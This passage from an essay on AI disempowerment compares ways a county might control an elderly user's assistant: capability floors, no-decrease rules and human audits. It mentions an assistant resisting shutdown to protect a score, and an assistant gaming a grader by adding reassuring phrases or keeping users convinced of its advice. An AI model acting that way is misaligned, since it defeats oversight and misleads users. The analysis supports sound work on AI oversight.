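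These ratings show why a developer can't rely on approval to detect disempowerment, since a user whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy may be very grateful. They don't show that people want to be disempowered. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, especially after May 2025. It rose within the riskiest subjects too, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. New models, changes in who left ratings, and changes in how willing people were to discuss their troubles may each have contributed.

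### A floor the system may not cross

Suppose the county now has to decide how to control Ruth's assistant. It could let the assistant follow her instructions but forbid any action that takes her below a threshold. This rule comes closest to Nussbaum's idea of an entitlement.

The assistant may have no permitted action, as Heitzig and Potham warned about their own limit. Suppose Ruth needs monitoring at night to keep her health at 5, but monitoring reduces her control over her home to 4. Without monitoring, her control is 7 and her health is 4. The assistant breaks the rule whether it monitors her or not. The county could tell it to minimise the total shortfall, but both choices fall short by one point. It is better for the assistant to ask Ruth, and its designers need to plan for that in advance.

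If Ruth was already below a threshold, the minimum condition doesn't protect her, because there is no life in Q\* to preserve. London and Heidari add that the assistant should at least not reduce her access to basic capabilities further. This is a reasonable emergency rule, but it leaves the county responsible for getting her back above the minimum.

Like the sufficiency rule, a floor leaves everything above it unprotected. Suppose the company that runs the assistant could save money by providing a more basic service that reduces users' affiliation scores. The cheapest service it can legally provide may bring every user down to a measured score of exactly 5. If the measurement is as likely to be too high as too low, about half of those users' true scores are below the floor. A safety margin would help, and so would measuring most carefully near the floor, where even a small average error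 can affect hundreds of people.

Engineers may not be able to guarantee the floor either. Gabriel noted in 2020 that the most promising method, constrained optimisation, required designers to specify every constraint fully in advance and tended to satisfy them only approximately. An approximate floor may be acceptable for how often Ruth sees her friends, but much less so for her access to medicine.

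### A rule that a score may not fall

The county could instead forbid the assistant from lowering Ruth's capability score, wherever it starts. This protects people well above the minimum, and the county doesn't have to set a threshold. But it does have to choose a baseline, and that choice can reverse the result.

In the first case below, Ruth has an illness that is getting worse. In the second, she is recovering from an operation.

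| Ruth's situation | Score now | Next year without the assistant | Next year with it | Baseline: now | Baseline: no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 7 | 5 | 6 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Recovering | 5 | 8 | 6 | Allowed | Forbidden |

London and Heidari's conditions compare a person's options before and after an interaction. This works well for a single event, such as locking the cooker, but less well for an assistant that stays for years. If we use today's score as the baseline, we blame the assistant for a decline even when it is slowing the illness, and credit it for a recovery even when it is holding the recovery back.

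Comparing Ruth with how she would have been without the assistant is fairer, but nobody can observe that alternative, and the company has an interest in making it look bad. The comparison also changes as Ruth comes to depend on the assistant. If her neighbours stop visiting because it does her shopping, life without it would be worse, so the assistant appears to help her more every year. London and Heidari point out that relying on a system for essential tasks makes a person more vulnerable to its failures. Like Heitzig and Potham's robot, an assistant that had to prevent any fall in her score might have a reason to resist being switched off.

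Small exceptions can also add up. No measurement is exact, so the county might allow a fall of 1 per cent with each decision. If the baseline moves down each time, 100 such decisions could leave Ruth with 37 per cent of her original score. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it goes out of date as her health and plans change.

Applying the rule to each person separately would protect existing advantages, including unfair ones. It would forbid a filter that blocks scam calls to Ruth, because the filter reduces what the scammers can do. If the rule applied only to the total across people, it would allow the filter, but it would also allow harm to Ruth whenever others gained enough. The rule therefore needs exceptions or weights, and choosing them requires the same judgements that made a capability score hard to build.

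### Audits by people

The county could also let the assistant work within ordinary safety rules and send auditors every few months to review its effects. The auditors could talk to Ruth, read a sample of her conversations with her permission, and ask whether she could still cook for friends if she wanted to. If something had gone wrong, they could require a change. Such an audit doesn't need a complete ranking, because auditors can report a loss of privacy and a gain in health without deciding how much of one is worth the other.

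Audits find problems only after they have happened, and a small sample can miss rare ones. At the rate of severe belief distortion in *Who's in Charge?*, auditors who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47 per cent chance of finding no cases. They would need to read about 3,900 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They could improve their chances by concentrating on conversations about relationships and health, or by using an AI classifier to choose what they read. If they used a classifier, they would also need to check the conversations it rejected.

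A measure that is good for auditing AI systems is also tempting to use as a training target. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers so that developers can train an assistant to give the ones people prefer. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing more selectively neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering answers. The paper concludes that developers should explicitly include empowerment as a training signal in preference models.

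That may well improve assistants, but it would also subject the measure to Goodhart's law. The researchers found that their AI grader sometimes gave different ratings to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on that grader's ratings could learn to tell Ruth exactly which message to send her son, then add the phrase. The measured rate of disempowerment would fall, but she would rely on the assistant as much as before. Using expressions of regret as the measure would be worse, since an assistant could reduce regret by keeping people convinced that its advice was right.

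This can happen even if developers never train on an audit. If they build 20 versions of an assistant and release the one with the best audit score, they still select for whatever the audit rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. The pressure is weaker than in training, and a fresh audit with different questions can reveal some of the error. The researchers recommend interviewing users and following them across many conversations. This would be useful here if developers didn't use the results to train the assistant or choose which version to release.

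Auditors must also be able to act on their findings. A company that studies its own product may be slow to publish bad results or to withdraw something its users like. An independent auditor has more freedom but may depend on the company for data. Even an excellent audit comes too late for harms that nobody can undo, such as a missed dose of essential medicine, so the county would also need a floor. But floors and no-decrease rules protect only what somebody thought to measure. An auditor who visits Ruth might learn that she has stopped phoning her friends because she hates the assistant listening, and could add privacy to the list.
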